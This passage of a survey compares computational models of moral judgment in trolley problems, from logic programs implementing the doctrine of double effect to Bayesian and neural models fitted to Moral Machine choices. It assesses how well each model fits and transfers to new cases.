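*The Weak Completion Semantics and Equality* (Dietz Saldanha, Hölldobler and colleagues, 2018) starts from a theory of human reasoning called weak completion semantics. It is a logic in which statements can be true, false or unknown, and new information can override default assumptions. Researchers had already used it to model how people reason about syllogisms and other tasks, so a successful account of trolley problems in the same logic would connect moral judgment with reasoning in general.

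The program represents a case as a collection of items, such as a trolley on the first stretch of track, two living people on the main track and one on the side track. Each event uses up some items and produces others. When the trolley reaches a person, for example, the program removes a living person and adds a death.

In Switch, the agent may act if acting leads to fewer deaths than doing nothing and would still save the people on the main track if the side track were empty. To check the second condition, the program removes the man from the side track and runs the case again. The people on the main track survive, so the act is permissible. In Loop, they die when the side track is empty, so double effect forbids the act.

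In the footbridge case, by contrast, the encoder represents the result of throwing the man as a dead body already blocking the track, and separately adds the fact that throwing him is an intentional direct killing. Dietz Saldanha and colleagues argue that the program could derive this fact, because the death is a direct effect of the throw. But in the story the trolley kills the man, so his death is a direct effect of the throw only because the encoder left out the collision.

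The idea of a direct killing does help with triple effect. Dietz Saldanha and colleagues treat pushing the man in Footbridge as a direct killing and turning the trolley in Loop as an indirect one, and they forbid only direct killings. Switch and Loop are then permissible and Footbridge is not, which matches the majority's judgments in all three cases in the Harvard survey. But the program needs a revised permissibility rule to reach this verdict on Loop, and they do not write that rule out.

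### Tracing causes without counterfactuals

Berreby and colleagues avoid counterfactual tests of causation because such tests fail when there is a backup cause. For example, Suzy shatters a bottle with a rock, but Billy would have shattered it with his own rock if she hadn't thrown hers. Suzy's throw is not a but-for cause, because the bottle would have broken without it, even though she clearly broke the bottle.

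Their program follows the events that actually occur. An event causes the facts that it starts, and a fact causes the events that require it, so the program can trace a chain from the agent's act to its distant results. It also needs a definition of prevention, because the good effect in a trolley problem is that something doesn't happen. One event prevents another if three things are true:

1. The first event ends a fact that the second requires, either directly or further back in the chain.
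2. Everything else that the second event requires is in place.
3. The second event does not occur.

The description of the world contains no moral labels. A separate set of rules classifies an event as undesirable if it takes away something a person has a right to, such as being alive. An act is then impermissible if it leads to an undesirable event that prevents another undesirable event. Three similar rules cover cases where the bad effect is the loss of a benefit or the good effect is a benefit gained. Berreby and colleagues equate using an event as a means with intending it, so the program does not represent intention separately.

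A single program covers both Switch and Footbridge. Five people stand on section 4 of the main track, one stands on section 3 of the side track, and another is on a bridge. If the agent throws the switch, the program records that throwing it prevents the crash with the five. The later crash on the side track prevents nothing, so throwing the switch is permissible. If the agent pushes the man off the bridge, the trolley hits him on section 2 and stops. The program records that this crash prevents the crash with the five, so the push is impermissible.

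The program therefore derives the label that the ACORDA encoder had to supply for Switch. Berreby and colleagues did not run Loop, but if the encoder connected the side track back to the main one, their rules would forbid diverting the trolley. Hitting the man would prevent the five deaths by stopping the trolley before it could return to the main track.

Man-in-front would be harder, because it contains a backup cause. In this program any crash stops the trolley, so it would stop at the man and never reach the heavy object behind him. The program would identify hitting the man as what saved the five, and would forbid an act that most people in the Harvard survey accepted. The removal test gives the majority's answer, because the object still stops the trolley if the man is deleted. Ignoring backups gives the right answer about who broke the bottle but the wrong one here. The encoder could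 fix this by specifying that a person of ordinary weight doesn't stop a trolley.

### Is the harm the collision or the death?

Each program deals differently with the problem of closeness, which arises because the agent in Footbridge needs the trolley to hit the man but doesn't need him to die.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord delete the man, and Dietz Saldanha and colleagues empty the side track. Both changes remove the man's body, the collision and his death together, so the encoder doesn't have to decide which of them is the harm. But the removal test then can't show what the man contributed to the rescue, which is why it gives the wrong result for the signalman.

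Pereira and Saptawijaya have to choose which event to cancel, and in Loop they choose the collision. Suppose they had added a rule that the man dies if the trolley hits him, and had cancelled his death instead. The trolley would still hit him and the five would still survive, so his death would count as a side effect and the act would be permissible. The same change would make the shove in Footbridge permissible. This problem doesn't arise in terror bombing, because the deaths themselves cause the terror.

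In HERA, the verdict depends on which events have a negative value. A model of Footbridge could have three equations: the trolley hits the man if the agent shoves him, the man dies if the trolley hits him, and the five die if the trolley doesn't hit him. If only deaths have negative values, HERA permits the shove, because the five would still be saved if the collision didn't kill the man. If the collision also has a negative value, HERA forbids the shove.

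HERA shows the same leniency in a published result about the sinking boat. Under double effect, it permits the crew to throw the heaviest person overboard, because the person's absence keeps the boat afloat and their death contributes nothing to that. Many people may accept this verdict, but perhaps because the victim would have drowned anyway, which plays no part in HERA's test for means.

Berreby and colleagues' program gives the usual verdict on Footbridge, that the push is impermissible, because it treats the crash as one event that both kills the man and stops the trolley. If the person encoding the same story split the crash into a collision that stops the trolley and a death that follows, the program would permit the push. The collision would no longer count as undesirable, because it would not itself take a life, and the death would be undesirable but would prevent nothing.

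Mikhail's answer to the closeness problem, which is to treat hitting a person without consent as a wrong in its own right, would fix most of these programs. Berreby and colleagues could add a right not to be hit, and a HERA encoder could give the collision a negative value. The verdict on Footbridge would then no longer depend on whether the encoder separates the collision from the death. But the programs can't infer from the causes that such contact is wrong, so a person still has to decide which kinds of contact count as harm.

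### Which answer to Loop is the right one?

The table gives each test's verdict under double effect. An asterisk marks a verdict reached by applying the published definition by hand.

| Test | What it changes | Switch | Footbridge | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Govindarajulu and Bringsjord | Deletes the man | Permissible | Impermissible | Impermissible* |
| Pereira and Saptawijaya | Cancels the collision | Permissible* | Impermissible* | Impermissible |
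| HERA, if only deaths have negative values | Cancels the death | Permissible | Permissible* | Permissible* |
| HERA, if the collision does too | Cancels the collision or the death | Permissible* | Impermissible* | Impermissible* |
| Dietz Saldanha and colleagues | Empties the side track | Permissible | Impermissible, from a stated fact | Impermissible |
| Berreby and colleagues | Nothing | Permissible | Impermissible | Impermissible* |

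Every test except the first version of HERA permits Switch and forbids Footbridge and Loop. Whether this counts as a success depends on how people judge Loop, and the builders disagree about that. In their work on ACORDA, Pereira and Saptawijaya took most people to judge Loop impermissible. Their later work on counterfactuals cites the narrow majority who judged it permissible and offers triple effect as a possible justification.

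Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also cite the Harvard survey as evidence that people permit the act in Loop, although they say double effect forbids it. Yet they justify automating double effect partly by saying that people's choices in the same survey "adhered to" it. The two claims can't both be true of the majority verdict on Loop.

Switching to the doctrine of triple effect would give the majority's answer on Loop, but that would be little evidence of whether the test for means is accurate, because the test classifies the man's death the same way under both doctrines.

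## Can a rule-based model predict how many people will approve?

The doctrine of double effect gives Switch and Man-in-front the same verdict, so predicting the 17-point gap between them in the Harvard survey requires a model that outputs a number. Research groups have built several such models since 2015. Most match human averages closely, but usually on very few cases and after their designers have adjusted them to fit.

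### Inferring an intention from an act

Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, model an observer who sees what the agent does but isn't sure why. Their model, from 2015, represents the agent's choice as an influence diagram. This is a chart of the available actions, the events that each would cause, and how much the agent values the results. The model derives an intention from the diagram in three steps:

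1. It finds the agent's best plan, the one with the highest expected value. Throwing a switch has a small cost, so the agent leaves it alone without a reason to act.
2. It lists what the agent can expect to happen under that plan.
3. It removes events from the diagram and finds the best plan again. The intention is the smallest set of events whose removal changes the plan. Everything else on the list is a side effect.

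In Switch, suppose that saving the five is worth 5 to the agent and the one man's death is worth −1, so the best plan is to throw the switch. This would still be the best plan if the man's death were removed from the diagram, so his death is a side effect. If the rescue of the five were removed, the agent would have no reason to throw the switch, so the agent intends to save them.

This test checks whether the agent would still act without the harm, whereas the tests for means in the logic programs check whether the five would still survive. The result therefore depends on what the agent wants. An agent who hates the one man and cares nothing for the five would not throw the switch if the man were absent, so that agent intends his death, even though the tracks are the same.

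The model also evaluates whole plans. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues describe a layout with one person on the main track and five on the side track, where a second switch can divert the trolley from the side track onto an empty one. Throwing the first switch sends the trolley towards the five, but an agent who intends to throw both will kill nobody. They expected people to approve of throwing the first switch, but left the experiment for future work.

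### Switch in numbers

The observer doesn't know what the agent wants, so the model assumes a 10% chance that the agent wants everyone dead. Otherwise, it assumes a separate 5% chance for each track that the agent wants the people on it dead. The model multiplies the value of each track's people by a random number to allow for errors of perception and judgment. If these numbers follow the exponential distribution that Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues use, an agent who wishes everyone well throws the switch five times in six.

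The table works through Switch by hand with the published parameters, ignoring the small cost of acting.

| What the agent wants | Share of agents | How many of them throw the switch | Share of agents who want this and throw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone to live | 81.2% | 5 in 6 | 67.7% |
| The five to live and the one to die | 4.3% | All | 4.3% |
| The five to die and the one to live | 4.3% | None | 0% |
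| Everyone to die | 10.2% | 1 in 6 | 1.7% |

In total, 73.7% of agents throw the switch, and 6.0% both throw it and want the one man dead. An observer who sees the switch thrown should therefore put the chance of a harmful intention at 6.0 ÷ 73.7, or about 8%. This is a graded version of Mikhail's presumption of innocence, because good intentions are the most likely explanation but their probability depends on the case.

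The model turns this into an approval rate with two curves. If *h* is the chance that the agent intended harm, and *d* is the number of lives saved minus the number lost, then

approval from intention = 1 / (1 + e^(−7(0.3 − *h*)))

approval from lives = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.3*d*))

predicted approval = 0.8 × approval from intention + 0.2 × approval from lives.

For Switch, *h* is 0.08 and *d* is 4, so the curves give 82% and 77%, and the prediction is 81%. If the agent instead diverts the trolley onto the five to save one stranger, the chance of a harmful intention rises to 49% and predicted approval falls to 22%.

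If the one person saved is the agent's brother, the prediction goes back up to 62%, because the act can be explained without any wish to kill. The model assumes a 55% chance that the agent follows a norm of putting loved ones first, in which case a brother counts as much as 30 strangers.

### What the correlation of 0.97 covers

To test the model, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues recruited 100 people through Mechanical Turk and showed them 11 versions of Switch in which a man named Hank threw the switch. Each track held one, two or five strangers, or Hank's brother, and at least one track held a single person. Participants answered whether Hank's action was permissible, whether he did it in order to kill those on the side track, and whether he did it in order not to kill those on the main track. They also placed his beliefs on a scale from "all lives should be valued equally" to "only loved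 ones should be valued".

The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the average answers, where 1 means that the two rise and fall exactly in step and 0 means that they have no such relation. People approved more when Hank saved more lives, and less when he killed his brother than when he killed a stranger. In every layout, people were more likely to think he acted to save than to kill.

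The model has nine adjustable numbers, which is a lot for 11 approval rates, though it also had to match 28 averages from the other questions. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues list five of the nine as free parameters, including the weight of 0.8 on intention, and the other four are constants in the two curves. The reported correlation is an overall figure, so it doesn't show how well the model predicts approval alone.

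A version with only three of the five parameters reached 0.95. It had no separate weight for intention, so the data are weak evidence of how much people care about intention and how much about lives. The two are also hard to separate in these cases because an agent who kills more people than he saves looks more likely to have wanted them dead.

No person's body stops the trolley in any of the 11 layouts. The correlation therefore shows that the model can account for the effects of numbers and brothers, but it is no evidence about the distinction between means and side effects. To test that distinction, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues relied on Loop, and they checked only the direction of the difference in approval between Loop and Switch. Their model implies that the agent in Loop intends to hit the man but not to kill him, which is the closeness problem again. They count the intended collision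 as an intention to harm, and so predict less approval for Loop than for Switch, as earlier experiments had already found.

### A score for every event

In *A Model of Empathy to Shape Trolley Problem Moral Judgements*, Wilson and Scheutz made predictions for all six cases. Their program describes each case as a sequence of states and lists what is true in each. Every fact or event has a utility, which is negative for an event such as the trolley hitting a man. If a fact or event is a means to saving the five, the program multiplies its utility by a number greater than 1. The program then adds up the utilities to score the act, and it scores doing nothing in the same way.

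A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this produces degrees of wrongness. Suppose a push is worth −1, a fall −2 and a collision −3, and the multiplier for means is 2. The man dies in all four cases below, so the table omits his death.

| Case | Push | Fall | Collision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man-in-front | – | – | −3 | −3 |
| Loop | – | – | −6 | −6 |
| Drop Man | – | −4 | −6 | −10 |
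| Footbridge | −2 | −4 | −6 | −12 |

Unlike Mikhail's rules, this method ranks the last three cases, and people rank them in the same order.

Wilson and Scheutz compared the program's scores with the approval rates that Mikhail reported for the six cases, and found a correlation of 0.949. Acting scored higher than doing nothing in the cases that most people accepted, and lower in the ones that most people rejected. In Loop, which 48% accepted, the two options scored about the same. Removing the multiplier made the fit worse, as did making all the utilities the same size.

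However, Wilson and Scheutz ranked the utilities of the program's 14 kinds of fact and event by intuition. They report that changing the exact values doesn't affect the results if the order stays the same, but changing the order can affect them greatly. Some of the ranking comes close to assuming the answer. Throwing a switch has a positive utility and pushing a man has a negative one, so a penalty for contact is built into the program.

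Wilson and Scheutz also wrote out the sequence of states and marked the means by hand, because the simulation meant to do this was unfinished. The sequence affects the score because the program counts a fact once for every state in which it holds. If an encoder splits the end of a story into two states, the program counts the man's death twice.

Wilson and Scheutz then extended the model to cases where the person on the side track is a relative or a two-year-old child. The extended model's scores correlated at 0.85 with the share of people who said they would throw the switch. All these cases have the same structure as Switch, so the original program would score them identically. The match therefore comes entirely from new terms for empathy, which they added to explain results of this kind.

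### Predicting choices from the value of a life

In psychological value theory, Dale Cohen and his colleagues propose that people facing a moral dilemma try to save whoever they value more, much as they would choose between any two things. The theory has no rule about using people as a means. *Why moral judgments change across variations of trolley-like problems* (Cohen and Quinlan, 2025) uses it to predict both what people choose and how long they take.

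The researchers first measure how much people value different individuals, without presenting a dilemma. They tell people that a chimpanzee is worth 1,000 and ask what other individuals are worth by comparison. Answers vary, so each individual gets a spread of values. The more two spreads overlap, the harder it is to tell which individual is worth more.

The model represents a decision as a random walk between two boundaries, one for acting and one for doing nothing. At each step, it draws a random value from each individual's spread and moves the walk towards saving the individual with the higher value. The first boundary the walk reaches determines the decision.

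In a simplified version, suppose each boundary is three steps away. If the more valuable individual has the higher draw 90% of the time, the walk ends in that individual's favour 99.9% of the time and takes 3.7 steps on average. If the spreads overlap more and the more valuable individual has the higher draw only 60% of the time, the walk ends that way 77% of the time and takes 8.1 steps on average. Similar values therefore make people slower and less consistent.

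With values alone, the model would treat Switch and Footbridge the same, because the same people are at risk in both. Cohen and Quinlan account for differences between such cases with a bias that shifts each step towards doing nothing. They propose that the bias depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If the condemned person will suffer horribly, wrongly doing nothing becomes worse, so the bias should shrink.

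They tested this in three experiments with American students, who decided in each trial whether to save one person by having another killed. In the third experiment, half of the trials specified a humane lethal injection for the person sacrificed.

| What happens if the participant does nothing | Chose to act | General bias against acting, in standard deviations | Variation explained | Variation explained in held-back data |
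|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person dies | 38% | 0.46 | 89% | 82% |
| One person is tortured to death | 44% | 0.16 | 83% | 74% |
| One person is tortured to death (injection in half of trials) | 48% | 0.13 | 88% | 80% |

The bias shrank as predicted. In the first experiment, the model without any bias explained only 52% of the variation, so a good part of the fit depends on parameters the researchers estimated from the choices themselves.

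The experiments are less informative about Footbridge. In the first two, some trials required strangling the victim while others didn't specify the method, and this made no detectable difference to how often people acted. Because the usual reluctance to use physical force didn't appear, these experiments couldn't test whether the model explains it. Cohen and Quinlan suggest that wrongly acting probably seems worse in Footbridge than in Switch, but they didn't measure how much worse. Unless somebody does, the bias can show how large the difference between the two cases is, but not what causes it.

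*Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a critique of Greene's account, presents the theory as a single process that explains judgments without a conflict between emotion and reason. The theory is more precise than Greene's, but the results don't rule out emotion, since a strong feeling about torture could be what changes the bias.

### Weighing outcomes

Neele Engelmann and Michael Waldmann point out that values of this kind cover only a choice between life and death, but an act can also improve the lives of people who were in no danger. In *Moral Reasoning with Multiple Effects*, the conference paper that preceded their 2022 model, they therefore assign a value to each state a person can be in: dead, threatened, normal or improved. They score an act by how it changes people's states compared with what would have happened otherwise.

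In one of the study's stories, a prime minister redirects a river to a village of 100 people who are dying in a drought, and ten people in another village die of thirst. Other versions varied the number who benefited, and replaced the people with animals or plants. In half of the versions, the river only improved the lives of people who were already well. The 432 participants rated from 1 to 10 how justified the act was. Whether the act saved lives or only improved them affected the ratings much more than how many it helped.

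A separate group of 250 people supplied the values. Scores calculated from these values explained 43% of the variation in average ratings across 24 conditions. That is far less than the other models explained, but the test was harder because the values came from people who never saw the dilemmas. Engelmann and Waldmann designed the model after seeing the ratings, so the result wasn't strictly a prediction.

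Engelmann and Waldmann (2022) published the full model, which concerns harms that are side effects, in *How to weigh lives*. Engelmann (2022) reports in *The role of causal representations in moral judgment* that the model accounted well for permissibility judgments in two experiments. The conference paper had already suggested that the type of action and the causes leading to the harm also matter, and Engelmann discusses how a future model might combine causes with values.

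Most trolley problems offer only two options, which may hide how people trade one value against another. *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues, 2022) used a dilemma that also allowed intermediate answers, such as sacrificing some lives to save some others. Many participants chose these compromises, and their choices responded consistently to changes in how many deaths each rescue would require. A model that outputs only the probability of one act can't represent a person who prefers a compromise.

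### What the CNI model measures

The CNI model also produces numbers from moral dilemmas, but for a different purpose. Gawronski and Ng (2024), in *Beyond Trolleyology*, explain that people can give the same answer to a trolley problem for different reasons. Someone who accepts pushing the man in Footbridge may care a great deal about saving the five, or may not mind killing. Someone who rejects it may object to killing, or may prefer not to act.

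The model uses four versions of each dilemma to separate these possibilities. In two versions of one dilemma, a hospital director can stop a virus with a medicine that will kill an infected student, which a moral norm forbids. In the other two, the director can save the student's life by sending her home, which a moral norm requires but which may spread the virus. Within each pair, the virus is deadly to children and the elderly in one version and causes only stomach cramps in the other, which changes whether acting does more good than harm.

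The model describes the answers with three probabilities. With probability C, a person chooses whatever has the better consequences. Otherwise, with probability N, the person follows the norm. If neither happens, the person does nothing with probability I and acts the rest of the time. For example, C = 0.3, N = 0.5 and I = 0.6 give these rates of acting:

| | Acting does more good than harm | Acting does more harm than good |
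|---|---|---|
| A norm forbids acting | 44% | 14% |
| A norm requires acting | 79% | 49% |

The three parameters can also be calculated from the rates of action in the table. C is the difference between the columns, 0.44 − 0.14 = 0.30. N is the difference between the rows divided by 1 − C, 0.35 ÷ 0.70 = 0.5, and I can then be calculated from the 14%. Trolley problems correspond only to the top left cell, where people with very different parameters can have the same rate of action. Someone with C = 0.1, N = 0.05 and I = 0.6 would also act 44% of the time while caring little about either consequences or norms.

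This makes the CNI model a measuring tool. Gawronski and Ng state that its parameters describe patterns in people's answers, not the mental processes behind them. *To kill or not to kill*, a review of such instruments, also lists it among measures of moral decision-making. The model can't predict how many people will approve in a new story, because it needs their answers before it can estimate anything.

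Among 702 Polish participants, sensitivity to consequences was more strongly related to answers in Switch, while sensitivity to norms was more strongly related to answers in Footbridge. A general preference for doing nothing was related only to answers in Footbridge, although this preference is the least reliable of the three measures. A predictive model should account for these differences between the dilemmas, which a single fixed weight for lives saved would miss.

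Gawronski and Ng also found that people follow norms less and prefer inaction more when asked what they would do than when asked what is acceptable. In a trolley problem, these two effects are opposed and can cancel out. Cohen and Quinlan asked people what they would do, while Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues asked what was permissible, so their results aren't directly comparable.

### How hard is it to fit six cases?

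A model overfits when its adjustable parts capture chance patterns in the data that wouldn't hold elsewhere. This happens easily with trolley data sets because they are so small. In ordinary regression, purely random features explain, on average, a share of the variation equal to the number of features divided by one less than the number of cases. Three random features would explain about 60% of the variation across six cases, and five would explain all of it. For Engelmann and Waldmann's single score and 24 conditions, the figure is about 4%, well below the 43% their score explained.

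Neither Wilson and Scheutz's model nor Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' is an ordinary regression, and both have constraints that random features lack. For example, a death can't have a positive utility in Wilson and Scheutz's program. So although the formula shows that a high correlation across a few cases is weak evidence, it doesn't show that either model overfits.

Very crude methods also predict approval well. In the Harvard data on Switch, Man-in-front, Loop and Footbridge, a program that outputs 1 when double effect permits the act and 0 otherwise correlates at 0.81 with approval. Counting how many of three features are present (the harm is a means, the agent touches the victim, the agent creates a new threat) gives a correlation of 0.98 with disapproval. The count involves no fitting, causal reasoning or inference about intentions. It does as well on these four cases as the sophisticated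 models do on theirs, so a new model should have to beat a baseline like this.

To solve the problem, researchers need more cases rather than more participants, because even 70,000 people judging three cases produce only three approval rates. Some researchers have since fitted models to millions of choices.

### Do any of these models transfer?

Wilson and Scheutz's model is rule-based, because its designers wrote both the penalty for means and the ranking of events. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' model is a hybrid that combines a hand-written definition of intention with parameters fitted to people's answers. Engelmann and Waldmann apply a utilitarian rule to values they measured. Psychological value theory has explicit steps but no moral principle, and the CNI model doesn't produce verdicts.

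Rules other than double effect can also yield graded predictions. *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* tests a model of the question "what if everyone did that?" using a story about overfishing. Versions of the story varied how many people wanted to fish in a new way and how many of them the lake could support. Approval dropped most sharply around the point where the fish would run out, as the model predicted. This is a more demanding test than six trolley stories because the model had to predict where the drop would occur.

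Among models of sacrificial dilemmas, psychological value theory comes closest to passing a test of transfer. Using values from an earlier study, it explained 74% to 82% of the variation in data not used to fit it. But the researchers split the data at random, so the held-back trials used the same kinds of story as the fitted ones. When the story changed, they estimated the model's bias again. Engelmann and Waldmann showed that values measured in one group of people can predict another group's judgments, but only where the harm is a side effect.

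Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' published parameters allow a rough test of their model on cases not used to fit it. In Loop, every agent who throws the switch intends the collision. If that counts as intending harm, *h* is 1 and predicted approval is 16%. If only an intended death counts, predicted approval is about 81%, the same as for Switch. The Harvard figure, 56%, is between the two.

The experiment by Levine and colleagues provides another test. When their version of Switch stated that Hank meant to kill the one man, 67% of participants accepted that this was why he acted. With *h* at 0.67, the model predicts 21% approval, but 49% approved. Part of the reason may be that the 11 original layouts contained no clear case of bad intentions. By the same hand calculation, *h* never exceeds 0.49 in any of them, so the curve was fitted without any cases above that value. Matching the 49% approval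 would require cutting the weight on intention from 0.8 to about 0.4, and matching the Harvard figure for Loop would require a weight of about 0.27.

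## Do models learned from people's choices predict better than hand-written rules?

Learned models predict better when they have very many choices to learn from and the new cases resemble the old ones. With only a few thousand choices, a simple formula whose terms a psychologist selected has done at least as well in the studies so far. In the largest comparison, which used millions of choices about driverless cars, a neural network outperformed such a formula by about one percentage point.

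### Learning from a few labelled cases

The philosopher Marcello Guarini trained an early neural network to classify cases of killing and letting die. *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)* (Wallach, 2007) describes a training set of 22 short cases. The correct output was "permissible" for a case in which Jack kills Jill and innocent lives are saved, and "not permissible" for one in which Jack kills Jill and makes a lot of money. Most cases also had a version with the names swapped, which should stop the network from treating Jack's killings differently from Jill's.

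Descriptions this short leave out most of what distinguishes the trolley problems. "Jack kills Jill and innocent lives are saved" is true of both Switch and Footbridge, so a network that receives only this sentence must produce the same verdict for both.

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy defends particularism, the view that people can judge cases well without general moral principles, and suggests that neural networks help to show how. In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, Guarini questions this using networks that classify moral cases. The argument relies on the idea of a "surveyable" standard, one short and simple enough for a person to take in. Such a standard can state that something counts for or against an act without settling the verdict. If a short list of such standards reproduces a network's output, the network fits principles even though nobody wrote them into it.

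MoralDM, which Morteza Dehghani, Emmett Tomai, Kenneth Forbus and Matthew Klenk built in 2008, kept hand-written rules and added a memory of earlier cases. One part of the program applied the rules, and the other searched for an earlier case with a similar structure and carried over its verdict. Suppose the memory contains Footbridge, and in the new case somebody pushes a man off a pier to stop a runaway boat. The wording differs, but the push, the collision and the rescue happen in the same order, so the program can match the man on the pier to the man on the footbridge and the boat to the trolley.

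In principle, a model can use one stored case in this way to decide many new ones, so analogy needs much less data than a neural network. But Switch also shares a lot with Footbridge, including the trolley, the five people and the one death, so the verdict on a new case depends on which similarities count most. Joseph Blass and Kenneth Forbus continued the work on analogy in 2015, comparing new cases both with single old ones and with generalizations that keep only what several old cases share.

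### Forty million choices about driverless cars

In 2018 Edmond Awad and colleagues published the results of the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors what a driverless car should do when it can't avoid killing somebody. The car can stay in its lane and kill one group, or swerve and kill another. The site collected about forty million decisions from more than 200 countries. A dilemma could include any mix of twenty kinds of character, such as a pregnant woman, a male doctor, a criminal and a cat.

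*Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) lists nine things the survey varied: staying or swerving, passengers or pedestrians, men or women, fat or fit people, low or high status, lawful or unlawful crossing, old or young people, more or fewer lives, and humans or pets. Seven of the nine concern who dies or how many die. Lawful or unlawful crossing concerns what the victims were doing, and only staying or swerving concerns how they come to die.

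The six trolley problems instead hold the victims fixed and change how the one man dies. In the Moral Machine, nobody pushes anyone and nobody's body has to stop the car, so every dilemma has roughly the structure of Switch. The site also asked which outcome people preferred, not whether an act was permissible. Critics have objected to using the answers as a guide for real cars, but the survey provides more data for a predictive model than any other described so far.

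### Estimating a person's values from eight answers

Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, fitted a model to small samples of these data. They first translated the characters into 18 more abstract features, such as being young, female or a doctor. Each respondent has a weight for each feature, and the value of an outcome is the sum of the weights of those it saves. If *U* is the value of swerving minus the value of staying, then

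probability of swerving = 1 / (1 + e^(−*U*)).

Suppose a respondent's weights are 0.6 for a human and another 0.5 if that human is a child. If swerving saves a girl and staying saves a man, *U* is 1.1 − 0.6 = 0.5, and the model predicts that this person swerves 62% of the time.

Each respondent judged 13 dilemmas in a session. Kim and colleagues fitted the model to the first eight answers and tested it on the last five. Eight answers are too few to determine 18 weights, so the model assumes that each person's weights vary around a group average, and it estimates that average and the individual weights together. It also estimates which weights are correlated. If people in the group who value infants highly also tend to value pregnant women highly, the model can use one answer about an infant to estimate both weights.

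This is a hierarchical Bayesian model, with one level for the group and one for individuals, and it updates both as answers come in. Kim and colleagues compared it with three simpler versions. The first used one value per character for all respondents, the second used one value per abstract feature for all respondents, and the third estimated each person's weights without using data from the group. They tested samples of 4 to 128 people and report that abstract features, individual weights and the group average each improved accuracy. The third version could not improve as the sample grew, because it estimated each person's weights from that person's answers alone.

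The largest of these samples contains only 1,024 training choices. The model can work with so few partly because a person decided in advance which features each character has. A model without those features would have to use the choices to learn that a girl and a boy have something in common.

Kim and colleagues also checked the model against response times, using 22,451 judgments from 1,727 Americans. People took longer to decide when the model's predicted probability of swerving was close to one half. Cohen and Quinlan's theory would also predict this.

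People's weights may not follow the normal, bell-shaped distribution that the Bayesian model assumes. *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning* (2020) tested how this affects predictions, using simulated respondents whose weights followed either a normal distribution or a skewed one. When the distribution was skewed, a neural network predicted better than the Bayesian model, even though the Bayesian model had the group's true average. The experiment shows that a wrong assumption about the group can make predictions less accurate. It provides no evidence about how real people decide, because the simulated respondents all used Kim and colleagues' formula.

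### How much data does a neural network need?

*Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) compares simple models with neural networks on 15.2 million real decisions in dilemmas where an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians. Much like Kim and colleagues' model, the simple models add up the value of each side and convert the difference into a probability, but they use one set of weights for everyone.

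The researchers started with three such models. The "utilitarian" one gave each of the twenty characters a value. The "deontological" one ignored the characters and had two principles, a penalty for swerving and one for pedestrians who were crossing illegally. The hybrid combined both models and had 22 weights. The neural network took the same facts about each dilemma as input and had more than 3,000 weights, but no built-in rules for combining those facts.

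The researchers trained all the models on about 80% of the dilemmas and tested them on the rest. The table also includes the later versions of the hybrid, which they built by studying the network.

| Model | Correct predictions on new dilemmas |
|---|---|
| Two principles only | 63.0% |
| Values of characters only | 71.9% |
| Hybrid of the two | 75.6% |
| Hybrid with six added contrasts | 76.0% |
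| With further contrasts | 76.4% |
| With pairs of conditions | 76.4% |
| With triples of conditions | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |

Adding two hand-written principles to the characters' values improves predictions by 3.7 points, three times the further gain from the network in the hybrid model. Disagreement between people leaves little room for further improvement. A program that always predicted the majority's answer to each dilemma would be right 80.4% of the time. This figure is probably too high, because the researchers calculated it on the same answers they used to find the majorities. If only one person has seen a dilemma, for example, that person's answer is the majority answer, so the program can't be wrong about it.

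The network's advantage appears only with a lot of data. In an earlier version of their comparison, Agrawal and colleagues trained the models on samples of different sizes. The simple models did very well with about as many decisions as a large laboratory experiment produces, and more data hardly improved them. The network did badly with a sample that small, but it kept improving and overtook the simple models above about 100,000 decisions. On the full 12.5 million decisions in that version, it scored 77.4%, compared with 76.3% for the simple model with both values and principles.

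This threshold can't hold in general, because the variety of dilemmas matters as well as the number of answers. The Moral Machine produced millions of different dilemmas, so a network could learn how one fact changes the effect of another. A network trained on the same number of answers to a handful of trolley problems would have learned much less.

### Using the network to correct the simple model

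Researchers usually improve a model by studying its biggest errors, but in very large data sets many of these come from noise in the data. In one dilemma, the car was heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, and could swerve into a dog and three cats. Of 649 respondents, 99.4% were recorded as choosing to kill the four people. In 44 similar dilemmas, only 11% to 26% did so, which suggests that the first set of answers was faulty. The hybrid predicted 11.5% and the network 16.8%, so changing the hybrid to fit the 99.4% figure would have made it worse.

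Agrawal and colleagues therefore compare the simple model with the network instead of the data. The reason can be put in one line. If each answer is the true tendency plus random noise, then

average of (data − model)² = average of (truth − model)² + variance of the noise.

Comparing the simple model with the network instead of the raw data removes the noise but adds the network's own errors. These shrink as the network receives more data. Once they are small enough, the network is a better guide than the raw data to what the simple model is missing. The researchers assumed this happens once the network starts to outperform the simple model. That is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it doesn't prove that every disagreement between the two comes from an error in the simple model.

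One correction in the earlier version involved a dilemma in which a car is heading for a pregnant woman who is crossing illegally, and can swerve into a cat that is crossing legally. The simple model predicted that 41% of people would save the woman, and the network predicted 80%. In fact, 78% chose to save her. The simple model's penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally had together outweighed the difference in value between a woman and a cat.

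In the formula, a prediction of 41% means that the woman's side is worth 0.36 less than the cat's. Adding 1.6 to the human side whenever the choice is between humans and animals raises the prediction to 78%. The researchers added a term of this kind and a similar one for old against young. These were two of six contrasts that the survey's designers had deliberately varied, so the researchers added the other four. They could have identified all six from the survey's design, without a neural network.

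Later rounds produced less obvious terms. The rule about saving humans before animals made the model overestimate how often people save criminals, so the model needed a separate term for criminals. Other terms combined conditions, such as a car heading for humans who are crossing illegally. After four rounds, the simple model and the network were equally accurate. The network stayed slightly ahead, at 0.833 to 0.830, on a second measure of how well a model ranks dilemmas by the likely choice.

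### Is the improved model still simple?

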